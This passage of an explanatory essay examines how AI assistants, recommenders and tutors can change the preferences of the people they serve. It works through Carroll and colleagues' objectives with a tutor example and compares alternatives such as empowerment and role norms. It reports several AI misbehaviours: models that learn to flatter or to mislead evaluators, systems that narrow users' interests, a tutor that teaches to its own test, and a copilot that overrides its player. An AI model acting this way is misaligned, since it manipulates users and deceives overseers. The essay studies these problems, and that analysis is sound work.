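A language model playing a user may be easier to manipulate than a person. Some people notice flattery and react against it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes users who stopped chatting with the AI and used it only for practical tasks, although one user wrote that people begin to accept the flattery out of loneliness. The rates of harm in the simulations are therefore a poor guide to the rates among real users.

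But a few people who reward the wrong behaviour are enough to create the incentive, and such people exist. In Cheng's experiments, flattery had a larger effect on how right people felt among those with a more positive attitude towards AI. Williams and colleagues also cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback taught models to mislead real evaluators about facts and code. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that models become more persuasive when developers train them on whether they convinced people, but cautions that there is limited evidence on how large the effects of more manipulative AI will be.

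Another objection is that developers do not train most chat models on long-run engagement. A paid rater usually compares single answers, and the model has no information about that rater, so it can't learn to exploit a particular person's weaknesses. Companies also train models on written principles and on examples that other models generate. This is a good reason to doubt that today's assistants have learned to reshape people's tastes over months. It is a weaker reason to doubt that they have learned to flatter, because flattery can raise the rating of a single answer, as OpenAI's update showed. The objection could also weaken if companies train more on user ratings, which cost them nothing, or on engagement, which is good for business.

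A short training horizon, where training counts just the next few reactions, removes only part of the incentive to change users. A system trained this way has no reason to accept worse ratings now for better ones later, as the assistant would have to do to narrow the man's interests. But the recommender trained for immediate engagement still shifted viewers' tastes. In Williams's main experiments, the model learned to lie even though conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. When the researchers tried up to ten steps, harmful behaviour did not increase much, but the training was too unstable to show what a better method would do.

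OpenAI's first statement about the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), attributed it partly to the company having "focused too much on short-term feedback" without fully considering how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Measuring satisfaction over a longer period might expose flattery that people enjoy at first and later regret. But if the developer counted only how satisfied people were at the end, the measure would also reward a system for making them easier to please.

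Developers can also lengthen the horizon without meaning to. Before a launch, OpenAI compares versions of a model by users' ratings and usage patterns. Keeping the more popular version resembles the outer loop in Krueger's experiments. A trial of a few days would mostly reward answers people like immediately, but a trial of months could favor the version whose users had become easiest to please.

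## Whose preferences count once the system has changed them?

The woman who went back to fast food had told her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. When she asks for a burger, the assistant has to go against either her earlier wishes or her present ones. If it has spent months soothing her worries about her health, it also helped produce her present wishes. A developer who wants the assistant to satisfy her preferences therefore has to decide which of them count.

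### A model in which the person can change

Researchers usually describe the task of a learning system as a Markov decision process. At each step the system observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and collects a reward, and the action affects which state comes next. A single fixed function determines the rewards. In 2024 Carroll and colleagues extended this model so that the person behind the rewards can change too:

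$$(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1}) \sim \mathcal{T}(\,\cdot \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t), \qquad \text{reward} = R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

Here $s_t$ is the state at step $t$, $a_t$ is the system's action, and $\theta_t$ is the person's outlook at that step, which includes her preferences and any beliefs or moods that affect how she judges the system. The function $\mathcal{T}$ gives the probability of each possible next state and outlook, so the system's actions can change both. The $\theta$ in the reward has no time subscript because any outlook can be used to score any step, even one at which the person had a different outlook. The model can therefore represent someone who is horrified today by the idea of being happily manipulated next year.

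Suppose a tutor has three lessons with a student, Ruth. For each lesson it can set easy work, set hard work or do nothing. Ruth starts with outlook A, in which she dislikes maths. Hard work gives her outlook B, in which she likes it, and easy work gives her outlook A. If the tutor does nothing, her outlook stays as it is. (Real students don't change this fast, but the sums are easier to follow.) She scores each kind of lesson like this:

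| Outlook | Easy work | Hard work | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (dislikes maths) | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| B (likes maths) | 1 | 8 | 3 |

The best plan is three easy lessons according to outlook A and three hard ones according to outlook B. No plan is best by every outlook the person could come to have, and Carroll and colleagues call such a situation normatively ambiguous.

They define influence by comparison with the no-system baseline, which in the model is what happens if the system does nothing. Over $H$ steps, a plan influences the person if

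$$P(\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \text{plan}) \neq P(\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \text{doing nothing})$$

An objective creates an influence incentive if every plan that is best under it influences the person. Without the tutor, Ruth would keep outlook A. Three hard lessons therefore influence her and three easy ones do not, even though the tutor also sets what she does in the easy ones.

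In a real school, Ruth's outlook would change even if the tutor did nothing. *Effects of affiliation-, achievement-, and power-related topics in mathematical word problems* cites several studies in which students' interest in maths declined over their school years. If Ruth liked maths now but would have lost interest on her own, a tutor that kept her interested would count as influencing her under this definition.

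### Eight objectives for three lessons

To turn the scores into a goal for the tutor, a designer has to choose which outlook to judge each lesson by. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of doing this.

| Objective | How it scores the lessons | Best plan for Ruth | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | By her outlook at the start of each lesson | Three hard | 18 |
| Final reward | By her outlook after the last lesson | Three hard | 24 |
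| Initial reward | By her outlook before the first lesson | Three easy | 15 |
| Natural-shifts reward | By the outlook she would have had at that point without the tutor | Three easy | 15 |
| Constrained real-time reward | As real-time reward, but only for plans that don't influence her | Three easy | 15 |
| Myopic reward | By her current outlook, one lesson at a time | Three easy | 5 each time |
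| Privileged reward | By one outlook that the designer trusts | Three easy (A) or three hard (B) | 15 or 24 |
| Pareto unambiguous desirability | By both outlooks, each of which must find the plan at least as good as doing nothing | A mixture | See below |

Under real-time reward, Ruth gives the first hard lesson 2 points, then changes her mind and gives the other two 8 points each. Final reward also favours hard work, but it doesn't count her initial dislike, because by the end she would give even the first lesson an 8. It would favour hard work even if there were only one lesson.

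Four objectives lead to easy work, for different reasons. Initial reward counts only outlook A. So does natural-shifts reward here, because Ruth would have kept outlook A without the tutor. The constrained version rules out plans that would change her, and of the rest, three easy lessons score highest. A myopic tutor chooses easy work because she would now score it 5 and hard work 2. Easy work keeps her at outlook A, so the tutor faces the same choice in the next lesson.

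Under privileged reward, the designer decides which preferences count. Carroll and colleagues include in this group the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal to aim for what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. Nobody can ask these hypothetical people what they want, so a designer would have to guess.

Developers already use rough versions of these objectives, often without intending to decide whose preferences count. A recommender trained for long-run engagement comes closest to real-time reward, since users click according to what they like at the time. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is harder to classify because the answer depends on what counts as a step. It resembles final reward if each step is a fragment of a word, because people judge an answer after reading all of it, and myopic reward if each step is a whole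 answer. Both comparisons depend on simplifying assumptions.

Some of the objectives also depend on whether scores mean the same thing under different outlooks. The 18 points for hard work add a 2 given under outlook A to two 8s given under outlook B. Suppose Ruth marks more strictly under outlook B and gives everything half as many points. She still prefers hard work to nothing, and nothing to easy work, by the same proportions. But three hard lessons then earn 10 points under real-time reward and 12 under final reward, so under both objectives the tutor would switch to easy work, which still earns 15.

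Carroll and colleagues construct a more extreme case in which a person has two possible outlooks and, with either, prefers that the system do nothing rather than act to change her. With the first outlook, she gives inaction 5 points and the action 0. With the second, she gives them 25 and 20. If she starts with the first outlook, doing nothing for two steps earns 10 points, while changing her and then leaving her alone earns 25. A system that maximises real-time reward would therefore change her because she gives higher scores with the second outlook, even though she opposes the change both before and after it.

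### Preference lock-in

Initial reward can lead to preference lock-in, which means holding a person to the preferences they had when the system learned them. Suppose that after the first lesson an aunt shows Ruth a good puzzle, and she comes to like maths. The tutor still maximises the scores she would have given at the start, so it sets more easy work. She now gives that work 1 point, and doing it makes her dislike maths again. The tutor changes her preferences even though her later opinions don't affect its reward.

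Carroll and colleagues give the example of a person playing a cooking game with a robot. At first she enjoys only delivering finished soups, but doing any task makes her enjoy it more. When she wanders to the far side of the kitchen, she could easily carry an onion back to the pot, which would raise the team's score. A robot that maximises her initial preferences has a reason to block her way, because she might find out she likes handling onions and want to do more of it.

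Periodically relearning Ruth's preferences may not solve the problem. If the tutor asks her again after a month of easy work, she will again say she prefers it. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) makes the related criticism that personalised assistants target the preferences they currently infer and so fail to allow for changes in the user or society.

Serving someone's initial preferences can also change the person. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. His assistant could motivate him to become one, but once he did, he would hate it. An assistant that maximises his initial preferences would push him into poetry and keep him there, because it counts only what he wanted before he tried it.

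Natural-shifts reward avoids this kind of lock-in by following the person's outlook as it would have developed without the system, but this means the system can't aim to improve on that development. If Ruth would have lost interest in maths at thirteen, the tutor would from then on judge its lessons by the standards of a girl with no interest in maths. More strangely, the constrained objective would require the tutor to make sure she lost interest at thirteen, as she would have without it, to avoid influencing her.

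### Why the planning horizon doesn't solve it

In Ruth's case, the length of the course determines what a tutor that maximises real-time reward will do. Over $T$ lessons, its options are

$$\text{hard work: } 2 + 8\,(T-1) \qquad\qquad \text{easy work: } 5\,T$$

Easy work earns more if there is only one lesson. With two lessons, both plans earn 10 points, and with three or more, hard work earns more.

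Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases in which a person has two possible outlooks and can't return to the first. If the system can earn a higher long-run average reward per step by changing the person than by any plan that leaves her outlook alone, then a system that maximises real-time reward has an influence incentive once its horizon is long enough. Similarly, the news assistant earned more reward by narrowing the man's interests when its horizon was 100 stories, but not when it was 20.

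A shorter horizon can therefore remove some incentives, and a system that plans only a few steps ahead also can't learn to change people in ways that take longer. But some influence is rewarded immediately. A clickbait headline gets a click now but makes the reader trust the site less later, and a system with a one-step horizon doesn't account for that loss of trust. Avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. But lengthening the horizon could replace one kind of unwanted influence with another, because the system might then learn to get users hooked, which a short-sighted system would not have learned to do.

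The better choice can also switch more than once as the system's horizon gets longer. In one constructed example, a system that changes the person loses 10 points at each of the first two steps, then earns 9 points, 8, 7 and so on, falling by one each step. A system that leaves her alone earns 1 point per step. Changing her gives the higher total if the horizon is between 6 and 15 steps, and leaving her alone does if it is shorter or longer.

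It can be hard to tell how far ahead a system plans. Suppose a video site always picks the next video with the highest predicted score. If the score is how long the user will go on watching in that session, which is what YouTube was optimising in 2016, the prediction already covers later videos, even though the site picks only one at a time. After each update, the site collects new data, retrains the predictor and again picks the highest-scoring videos. Carroll and colleagues argue that, with accurate enough predictions, repeating this would lead to the same choices as planning the whole session in advance. The same could happen with a tutor that picks each exercise based on the student's predicted satisfaction at the end of term.

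### Requiring both outlooks to agree

The last objective, Pareto unambiguous desirability, is the authors' own proposal. A plan qualifies only if every outlook the person could come to have rates it at least as highly as doing nothing. For Ruth, doing nothing for three lessons earns 9 points by either outlook, so a plan needs

$$\sum_{t} R_A(a_t) \geq 9 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_{t} R_B(a_t) \geq 9$$

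The plan must also be Pareto efficient, which means that no other qualifying plan is better by one outlook without being worse by another.

| Plan | Points by outlook A | Points by outlook B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three hard lessons | 6 | 24 | Fails by A |
| Two hard, one easy | 9 | 17 | Allowed |
| One hard, two easy | 12 | 10 | Allowed |
| Three easy lessons | 15 | 3 | Fails by B |
| Nothing | 9 | 9 | Qualifies, but one hard and two easy is better by both |

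Teaching one lesson of each kind and leaving one slot empty also qualifies, and earns 10 and 12 points. But the tutor could do better by tossing a coin to choose between the two allowed mixtures, which earns 10.5 and 13.5 points on average.

The rule never adds points from different outlooks, so it doesn't matter if Ruth marks more strictly once she likes maths. The rule also resembles a test that philosophers have proposed for nudges, attempts to steer people's choices without forcing them. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein accept a nudge if people judge afterwards that it left them better off. Richard Pettigrew objects that a manipulative nudge could change that judgement too, and asks that people approve both before and after. Three hard lessons would pass Paul and Sunstein's test, because Ruth ends up loving maths, but fail Pettigrew's.

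Even a plan that Ruth would approve under both outlooks can go badly. Under each outlook she judges the plan as a whole, so the rule gives the same result whatever order the lessons come in. If she gets one easy lesson and then two hard ones, she gives them 5, 2 and 8 points at the time, and she ends up liking maths. If the easy lesson comes in the middle, she gives them 2, 1 and 2, because each lesson comes when her outlook doesn't suit it. That adds up to 5 points, compared with 9 for no lessons.

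The result also depends on what "doing nothing" means. Suppose the alternative to the tutor is an ordinary class that Ruth would score 4 with outlook A and 6 with outlook B. The minimum for an acceptable plan then rises to 12 points with outlook A and 18 with outlook B. No mixture of hard and easy work meets both minimums, so the only acceptable plan is to leave her in the class. Researchers have compared social media recommenders with chronological feeds, random recommendations and no platform at all, and each comparison can give a different answer.

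In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) object that doing nothing always satisfies the rule, so the rule would probably often recommend it. The objection is too strong in Ruth's case, since both outlooks prefer some lessons to none. Carroll and colleagues give a similar example, in which Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. An assistant could encourage either career, because the undecided Taylor, the future cook and the future teacher all agree that staying undecided is worst. But the objection holds where outlooks conflict more sharply, and Carroll and colleagues accept that the rule may be too restrictive for many uses. If no action satisfies it, they write, developers may need to ask whether they should build the system at all.

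### The same numbers with a different story

The example of Ruth's tutor can be adapted to the assistant that chooses the man's news, with ordinary news in place of easy work and conspiracy videos in place of hard work. At first he gives news 5 points and conspiracy videos 2. One video converts him, and he then gives conspiracy videos 8 points and news 1.

The calculations stay the same. Under real-time or final reward, the assistant turns him into a conspiracy theorist. Initial, natural-shifts, constrained and myopic reward all keep him on ordinary news. That looks sensible here, but the same choice gave Ruth only easy work. The rule that both outlooks must agree would allow one or two conspiracy videos out of three. Anyone who thinks Ruth should get mostly hard work and the man no conspiracy videos can't get both results from an objective that uses only these numbers.

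Carroll and colleagues illustrate this point with two examples. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she would score at −100, or leave her alone, which she would score at 10. Once she has exercised and feels energetic, she scores nudges at 100 and being left alone at −100. The numbers are the same for Bob, whom an AI system can turn into a conspiracy theorist. The researchers conclude that it may be impossible to identify the right behaviour from the mathematical structure alone. The rule that all outlooks must agree stops the system from turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist, but it also stops the trainer from nudging Diana to exercise.

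The obvious reply is that the model leaves out the facts that distinguish the cases. Conspiracy theories are mostly false, the man didn't ask for them, and Ruth knows that she is there to learn. A designer could add all of this to the model. But someone would then have to decide that truth and consent matter, and how much, and the designer could not read that decision off the scores. (Whether an assistant could aim at something other than preferences is a further question.)

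Diana may also have hired the trainer because she wanted someone to push her. In the model, a person can express such a wish only indirectly, through the scores she gives to particular actions. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting people score changes in their own outlook as well. Building on this idea, Kanwal and Tran would let people's preferences about being changed limit what a system may do, without requiring every outlook to approve each plan. One of their limits is that the person should not regret the course of events once she has her final outlook.

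By itself, this limit has the same weakness as final reward, because a man who has come to believe in a conspiracy may regret nothing. Kanwal and Tran also want protections against manipulation and false beliefs, and he would have to rely mostly on those. They are probably right, though, to separate what the AI chooses from what its designers choose. Ruth's tutor picks the exercises, but a designer decided whether she has a button to ask for a harder one.

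### What a student can't yet enjoy

Ruth came to like hard maths after one lesson, but real students usually have to learn to do it before they like it. A designer could include skill in the model, as part of the state or of the person's outlook, but the eight objectives measure only how much someone likes what she gets.

Suppose Ruth gives hard work 2 points until she has done $k$ hard lessons, and 8 points after that. Hard work then earns more than easy work over $T$ lessons if

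$$2k + 8\,(T-k) > 5\,T, \qquad \text{that is, if } T > 2k$$

If she needs ten lessons to learn the skill, a tutor that maximises real-time reward will choose hard work only if the course is longer than 20 lessons. A short horizon that prevents slow manipulation can therefore also prevent slow education. On a shorter course, the tutor would keep giving her easy work and she would keep rating it 5. Her ratings would not show that she could have enjoyed something else more.

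The philosopher John Rawls gives one reason to expect that Ruth would enjoy algebra. *The Aristotelian Principle in Mill and Kant* (O'Meara, 2015) summarises his view that most people, though not necessarily all, prefer to use abilities that are more challenging to realise. This is a generalisation about human nature, so a tutor can't infer from it how much Ruth in particular would like algebra.

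Some experimental evidence suggests that doing well affects how much people want to learn. In *Academic motivation–achievement cycle and the behavioural pathways* (2025), 309 Dutch undergraduates spent an hour learning English words. Halfway through, the researchers falsely told them that their results were getting worse. Earlier achievement predicted later motivation, but motivation did not predict later achievement. The results of the false feedback only partly supported the conclusion that achievement *causes* motivation. The feedback changed how well students thought they were doing rather than how skilled they were, and an hour is too short to show how anyone comes to like a subject.

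Evidence from ordinary schooling is harder to interpret. In *Expectancy and intrinsic value*, young adolescents who did well in science also tended to find it interesting and enjoyable, but their past performance explained most of this link. Researchers often study such links by measuring both things several times and checking which predicts later changes in the other. Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2024) note in *Cracking Chicken-Egg Conundrums* that these methods are highly controversial. Ability probably affects what students enjoy, but nobody could use these results to estimate Ruth's future enjoyment.

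A system can also mistake a lack of skill for a preference. Carroll and colleagues note that a program inferring preferences from behaviour may conclude from an unskilled chess player's moves that he is trying to lose. Similarly, a tutor could take Dana's mistakes on hard problems as a sign that she doesn't want such problems. It could often correct that error by asking her.

Asking helps less when the preference is real but exists only because the person lacks the skill. After a year of easy exercises, Dana might honestly say that she likes them and finds anything harder unpleasant. The tutor would have identified her preference correctly, but her satisfaction would be weak evidence that it had served her well, because she would probably be just as satisfied if it had held her back.

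Even the rule that every outlook must agree can fail Dana, because it considers only outlooks she can reach. If the tutor underrates her so badly that it predicts she will never manage hard work, its calculations include no future Dana who enjoys hard work. Only her present outlook remains, so the best plan the rule allows is three easy lessons, even though a Dana who had come to enjoy hard work would object to it.

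A tutor still shouldn't always side with the future student who loves maths, because some people become good at maths and still dislike it, and they may have better things to do with their time. The tutor also can't simply trust the outlook of whoever has tried both options, since the man who now believes in conspiracies has also seen ordinary news. But if Dana could do both kinds of work and still chose the easy kind, her choice would be much better evidence of her tastes than it is while easy work is all she can do.

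## Can an assistant aim at something other than preferences?

Since the 1980s, philosophers have argued about people who are content with too little because they have known nothing better, much as Dana is with easy algebra. They call these preferences adaptive because people have fitted them to their circumstances, and they usually discuss them in relation to poverty or the position of women.

### The fox and the grapes

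In a fable by La Fontaine, a starving fox can't reach some ripe grapes, so he declares them unripe and walks away. Jon Elster's 1983 book *Sour grapes* uses the fox to argue against the view that a society should simply satisfy people's wants. By that standard, keeping the grapes from the fox does him no harm, since he thinks they are sour. But he thinks so only because he can't have them, so his opinion can hardly justify keeping them from him.

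The economist Amartya Sen made a similar argument about poverty. Ingrid Robeyns's textbook chapter *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* (LibreTexts) quotes his remark that someone who is hungry, homeless and ill can still be happy if she has learned to "take pleasure in small mercies". A government that measured only satisfaction would conclude that she needs little help. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum argues in *Adaptive preferences and women's options* (2001) that some preferences are a bad basis for policy. She defends a list of central capabilities, things that everyone should be able to do or be, and admits that many women have not wanted some of them for themselves.

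The usual objection is that this permits paternalism, because if what people say doesn't settle what is good for them, someone else will have to decide. The free-market think tank IEA makes the charge in the title of an article, *Amartya Sen as Paternalist*. Nussbaum's partial answer is that governments should aim for capability rather than actual behaviour. A woman should be able to take a job, for example, but she decides whether to take one.

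Having an option may not be enough, though, if people have learned not to take it. LibreTexts describes research by Tania Burchardt on British 16-year-olds who were all able to stay in full-time education. Whether they chose to stay depended heavily on past deprivation.

Outsiders can also see adaptation where there is none. The philosopher Serene Khader warns that they may mistake a lack of means for a state of mind, overlook a trade-off someone has made, or fail to recognise a good life in an unfamiliar culture. And giving up a desire can be wise. Breakey, in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, connects the idea with ancient philosophy, and Elster's chapter opens with a remark that the fox would be a good Buddhist if he hadn't deceived himself about the grapes.

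Unlike the fox, who wanted the grapes before he despised them, Dana may never have wanted hard algebra. Khader's definition doesn't clearly fit her either. It requires that a preference conflict with basic flourishing, that bad conditions produced it, and that the person would not have formed it under good ones. Liking easy algebra hardly threatens basic flourishing, so the case for overriding Dana's preference is weaker than the case for feeding someone who has learned to live with hunger. But Dana is a student, and most people accept that a school may ask children to do work they wouldn't choose. The man with the three-line news summaries, by contrast, is an adult who never asked anyone to educate him.

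### What Dana would want if she knew more

An assistant could aim for informed preferences, meaning what a person would want if she had the relevant facts. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe the idea, the system assumes that she has underlying preferences that she doesn't fully know. It models her beliefs, works out what she would choose if she had correct beliefs, and acts on that choice. A more ambitious version also models how she reasons, to infer what she would want after thinking harder.

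This would help if Dana avoids hard problems because a year of easy ones has convinced her that she is bad at maths. The tutor should tell her that she has little evidence for that belief and offer her something harder. Kanwal and Tran mention their earlier research, in which students' educational preferences rested partly on mistaken folk theories and changed when the researchers corrected those theories.

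But Dana might know all this and still prefer easy work, because she has never been able to do any other kind. She lacks skill and experience, and gaining them would change more than what she knows. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see the same limit when someone's values drift, or adapt to an oppressive or addictive environment. The new preferences are no better informed than the old ones, so the method can't choose between them.

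A designer could require the imagined Dana to have experience as well as facts. According to *Well-being, preference formation and the danger of paternalism*, philosophers who define well-being by informed desires sometimes respond to adaptation with stricter requirements like this one. Stricter requirements make it easier to override what people actually want, and highly idealised preferences cannot guide a planner in practice. A tutor that underestimates Dana's ability would also predict that an experienced Dana still couldn't do hard work and would therefore prefer easy work.

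### What a good teacher would do

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system should aim to follow the norms of its social role rather than satisfy preferences. An AI tutor, for example, would try to do what a good tutor does. For general-purpose assistants, they sketch an ideal assistant that doesn't presume to know what a person wants, doesn't pretend to know the best option when a choice is hard, and lets the person's values grow without manipulating them. It might also refuse to help the person harm others.

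They argue that developers already do something like this without describing it that way. Raters who compare two answers for helpfulness or truthfulness apply a standard rather than reporting what they would like for themselves. Developers could therefore keep much of their current training method and make the standards explicit.

A good teacher would be glad that Dana is content but wouldn't treat contentment as the goal. She would set Dana a harder problem now and then, explain why, and see how Dana responds. She wouldn't first need to show that Dana would come to enjoy it.

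Norms of conduct are also fairly easy to test. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) includes a test in which a simulated user, typically a student with coursework, wants guidance on a question without being told the answer. One question is about overfitting, where a statistical model fits the quirks of its data too closely. An assistant scores well if it gives the student the background and support she needs but lets her work out the answer. But the test covers a single conversation rather than a year of teaching, so a tutor could get full marks for patiently guiding Dana through a problem she could have solved long ago.

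The main difficulty is deciding whose idea of a good teacher to use. Teachers who give weak pupils repetitive practice of basic skills presumably think this is good teaching, so a tutor trained on their judgements would learn to favour it too. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake in a system to negotiate its norms. When raters judge whether something is harmful, they suggest giving priority to the people it affects most, who also tend to know more about its effects. For a tutor, that could mean asking students whom schools once placed at too low a level.

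### Keeping her options open

An assistant could also try to increase what a person is able to do, without guessing what she wants. Researchers call this goal empowerment and define it as the control a person has over future states of the world:

$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(A)} I(A; S' \mid s)$$

Here $s$ is the present state, $A$ is the person's action or sequence of actions, and $S'$ is the state that follows. The mutual information $I$ measures how much you can learn about the result from the action, and the maximum is over all the ways she could choose her actions. If each action reliably leads to one result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different results she can reach. Suppose Dana's screen has two buttons. She has 1 bit of empowerment if one brings an easy exercise and the other a hard one, and none if both bring easy exercises.

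In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) tested the idea on a grid where four heavy blocks hemmed in a simulated person. An assistant could move the blocks but didn't know where the person wanted to go. Some versions of the assistant guessed the goal from the person's movements, while another tried only to increase the number of places the person could reach.

| Assistant | Person reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
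|---|---|---|
| Guesses between two goals, one of them correct | 100% | 2.57 |
| Guesses between two goals, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Treats every square as a possible goal | 50% | 2.27 |
| Increases empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

The guessing assistants failed when they pushed a block onto the real goal. The person then stood beside the block and waited, which gave the assistant no evidence of its mistake. Dana's tutor was in a similar position. The assistant that increased empowerment avoided this failure, but the person needed almost twice as many steps as with a correct guess.

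Du and colleagues also had 20 people land a simulated spacecraft with the help of an AI copilot. With a rough measure of empowerment added to the copilot's reward, players landed successfully 33 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent without it. But when the researchers gave this measure too much weight, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, which let the craft still go almost anywhere but didn't help the player land.

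People often have good reasons to give up options. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) point out in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* that a family with a child has fewer choices of holiday, yet nobody wants an assistant that discourages people from having children. If Dana decided to give up maths for the violin, a tutor that aimed to keep as many options open as possible might discourage the switch.

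Myers and colleagues use effective empowerment, which measures the control people exert through what they currently do rather than the most they could exert. It is easier to estimate, and in a cooking game their assistant helped a simulated cook more than Du's method did. If Dana presses the hard button 5 percent of the time, her two buttons give her only 0.29 bits by this measure, and if she never presses it, they give her nothing. In that case, a tutor that looked only at her present habits would lose nothing by removing the button.

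The method can work well for people who already have the skill. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding assistant trained to complete only code that a language model can easily predict, then stop and leave the next decision to the programmer. In a study with 18 people, 78 percent said they would enjoy using it more than a standard assistant. Participants accepted 8.1 percent of its suggestions, compared with 6.2 percent of the standard assistant's. A student, however, may need to practise those predictable steps.

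Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, count the goals a person could attain rather than the states she can influence. Leaving out a discount for delay, and with the setting they prefer, her power is

$$\log_2 \sum_g C_g^2$$

where $C_g$ is her chance of attaining goal $g$ if she pursues it. Say Dana is certain to solve easy problems and has a 10 percent chance with hard ones. Her power is then $\log_2(1 + 0.01)$, or 0.01 bits. If teaching raised her chance to 90 percent, it would be 0.86 bits. A tutor with this objective therefore has a reason to teach her, and the reason doesn't depend on her liking hard problems. But the chances come from the tutor's own model of Dana. If the model implies that she will never get beyond 10 percent, teaching her appears pointless.

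The formula also counts what Dana can attain with help, so a tutor could raise her power by doing the hard problems for her whenever she asks. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the system assume that it might one day fail, which would give it a reason to reduce her dependence on it. They concede that the system might give people false beliefs about one another if that helped those people attain more goals. Their paper is theoretical and includes no experiments.

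Helping one person can also leave others with fewer options. In an example from *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025), a bystander could reach several futures before an assistant began helping someone else, but afterwards every action the bystander took led to the same future.

### Governing how preferences form

Designers could limit how a system may change people's preferences instead of choosing which preferences it should satisfy. Besides the limits on regret and false beliefs, Kanwal and Tran propose three more constraints. A system should not set a person's short-term wants against her deeper values or change her preferences too much, and when it is unsure what she wants, it should protect her options.

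The limit on influence compares two versions of the person, one who uses the system and one who follows some baseline instead:

$$\Delta_t = d\big(\mathbb{E}[\theta_t \mid \text{system}],\ \mathbb{E}[\theta_t \mid \text{baseline}]\big), \qquad \sum_t \Delta_t \leq B$$

Here $\theta_t$ is her preferences at time $t$, $d$ is a measure of distance, and $B$ is the total influence the designer allows. A second limit caps the gap at any one time. Kanwal and Tran note that in education the right baseline may be a human tutor rather than no intervention.

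How much the AI tutor has influenced Dana depends on the baseline. Suppose that after a year with it, her liking for hard maths is 2 on a scale from 0 to 10. If it would also have been 2 without any tutor, the AI tutor has had no measurable influence on her. If a good human tutor would have brought her to 7, keeping her on easy work counts as a large influence. But a human tutor with low expectations might also have left her at 2, and by that comparison the AI tutor again has no measurable influence.

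Kanwal and Tran leave the measure of distance, the limits and the baseline for others to choose. They also admit that comparing people with how they would have developed on their own isn't enough when that development already reflects discrimination or addiction. Then a system may have to intervene to protect someone's ability to direct her own life, and the designer needs some view of which changes are improvements.

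A related approach is to ask whether a person's values changed in a legitimate way, whatever they changed into. Drawing on Ammann's 2023 distinction between legitimate and illegitimate value change, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a good assistant lets people change through exploration, reflection, deliberate choice or even drift, but does not manipulate or restrict their values. This describes what went wrong for Dana better than any score does. Her taste for easy work developed under a restriction she didn't choose and probably didn't notice. But every lesson restricts what a student works on, and nobody has yet clearly distinguished the restrictions that help students learn from those that hold back their development.

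### Why ability is no neutral substitute

A designer who distrusts preferences might aim for ability instead, since an exam can measure it. But someone has to choose which abilities count. Nussbaum drew up her list knowing that many people would reject parts of it. The people concerned could vote on a list, but LibreTexts explains that a group brought up to expect little may leave out capabilities that it wrongly believes are out of reach.

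Counting options still requires the designer to make the choice. If the designer treats easy and hard exercises as one option each, adding the hard kind takes Dana from 0 bits to 1. If the designer distinguishes 16 types of easy exercise, she starts with 4 bits, and adding the hard kind adds only 0.09. The tutor could then raise her total far more by inventing new types of easy exercise than by adding the hard kind.

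A system can also teach to its own test. A tutor rewarded according to its own estimates of Dana's mastery could concentrate on skills that improve quickly, or set exercises that resemble the ones it uses for scoring. Its estimates would rise whether or not Dana could apply those skills elsewhere. Using an outside exam makes this harder, but a tutor trained on enough exam results would learn to teach to that exam too. The exam might give marks for fast factoring but not for explaining a proof.

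### Comparing the four aims

| Aim | Does it override what Dana says? | What can developers measure? | What could keep her on easy work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed preferences | Yes, on behalf of a better-informed Dana | Her beliefs, but not an imagined person's choices | A low estimate of what she could learn to enjoy |
| Norms of a good teacher | Yes, openly | The tutor's conduct | A norm that weak students need easy practice |
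| Empowerment | Mainly when she wants to give up options | Control in simple games, with rougher estimates elsewhere | A low estimate of what she could do with an option |
| Limits on how preferences form | Sometimes, depending on the baseline | Little so far | A baseline with equally low expectations |

Empowerment looks the least paternalistic, which is an advantage for an adult like the man with the news summaries. He can keep the option of reading long articles without ever opening one. The advantage is smaller for a child learning maths. Dana can't keep the option of studying physics open without doing some algebra now, so a tutor that protects her future options may have to overrule her today.

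Role norms are easier to check than the other aims, because an auditor can review what a tutor did without knowing what Dana would have wanted. They are also easier to contest. Parents and students can't easily dispute a model's idea of what an ideal Dana would want, but if a school writes down that every student should regularly get difficult work, they can object to the rule or complain when the tutor breaks it.

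None of the four aims protects Dana from the loop by itself, because a tutor could pursue any of them with the same low estimate of what she can do. The aims also overlap more than the table shows. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite Du's work when they say a good assistant empowers people to make informed choices, and Kanwal and Tran include empowerment among their constraints. A rule that Dana gets one hard problem a week, regardless of the tutor's estimate of her ability, would be compatible with all four.

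## How can anyone tell whether a prediction came true or was made true?

Whatever a tutor's goal, its developers need to find out whether its low estimates were accurate to begin with or came true because the tutor acted on them. They usually check a prediction model by comparing its predictions with what happened, but a self-fulfilling prediction also passes that check.

### A better score after doing harm

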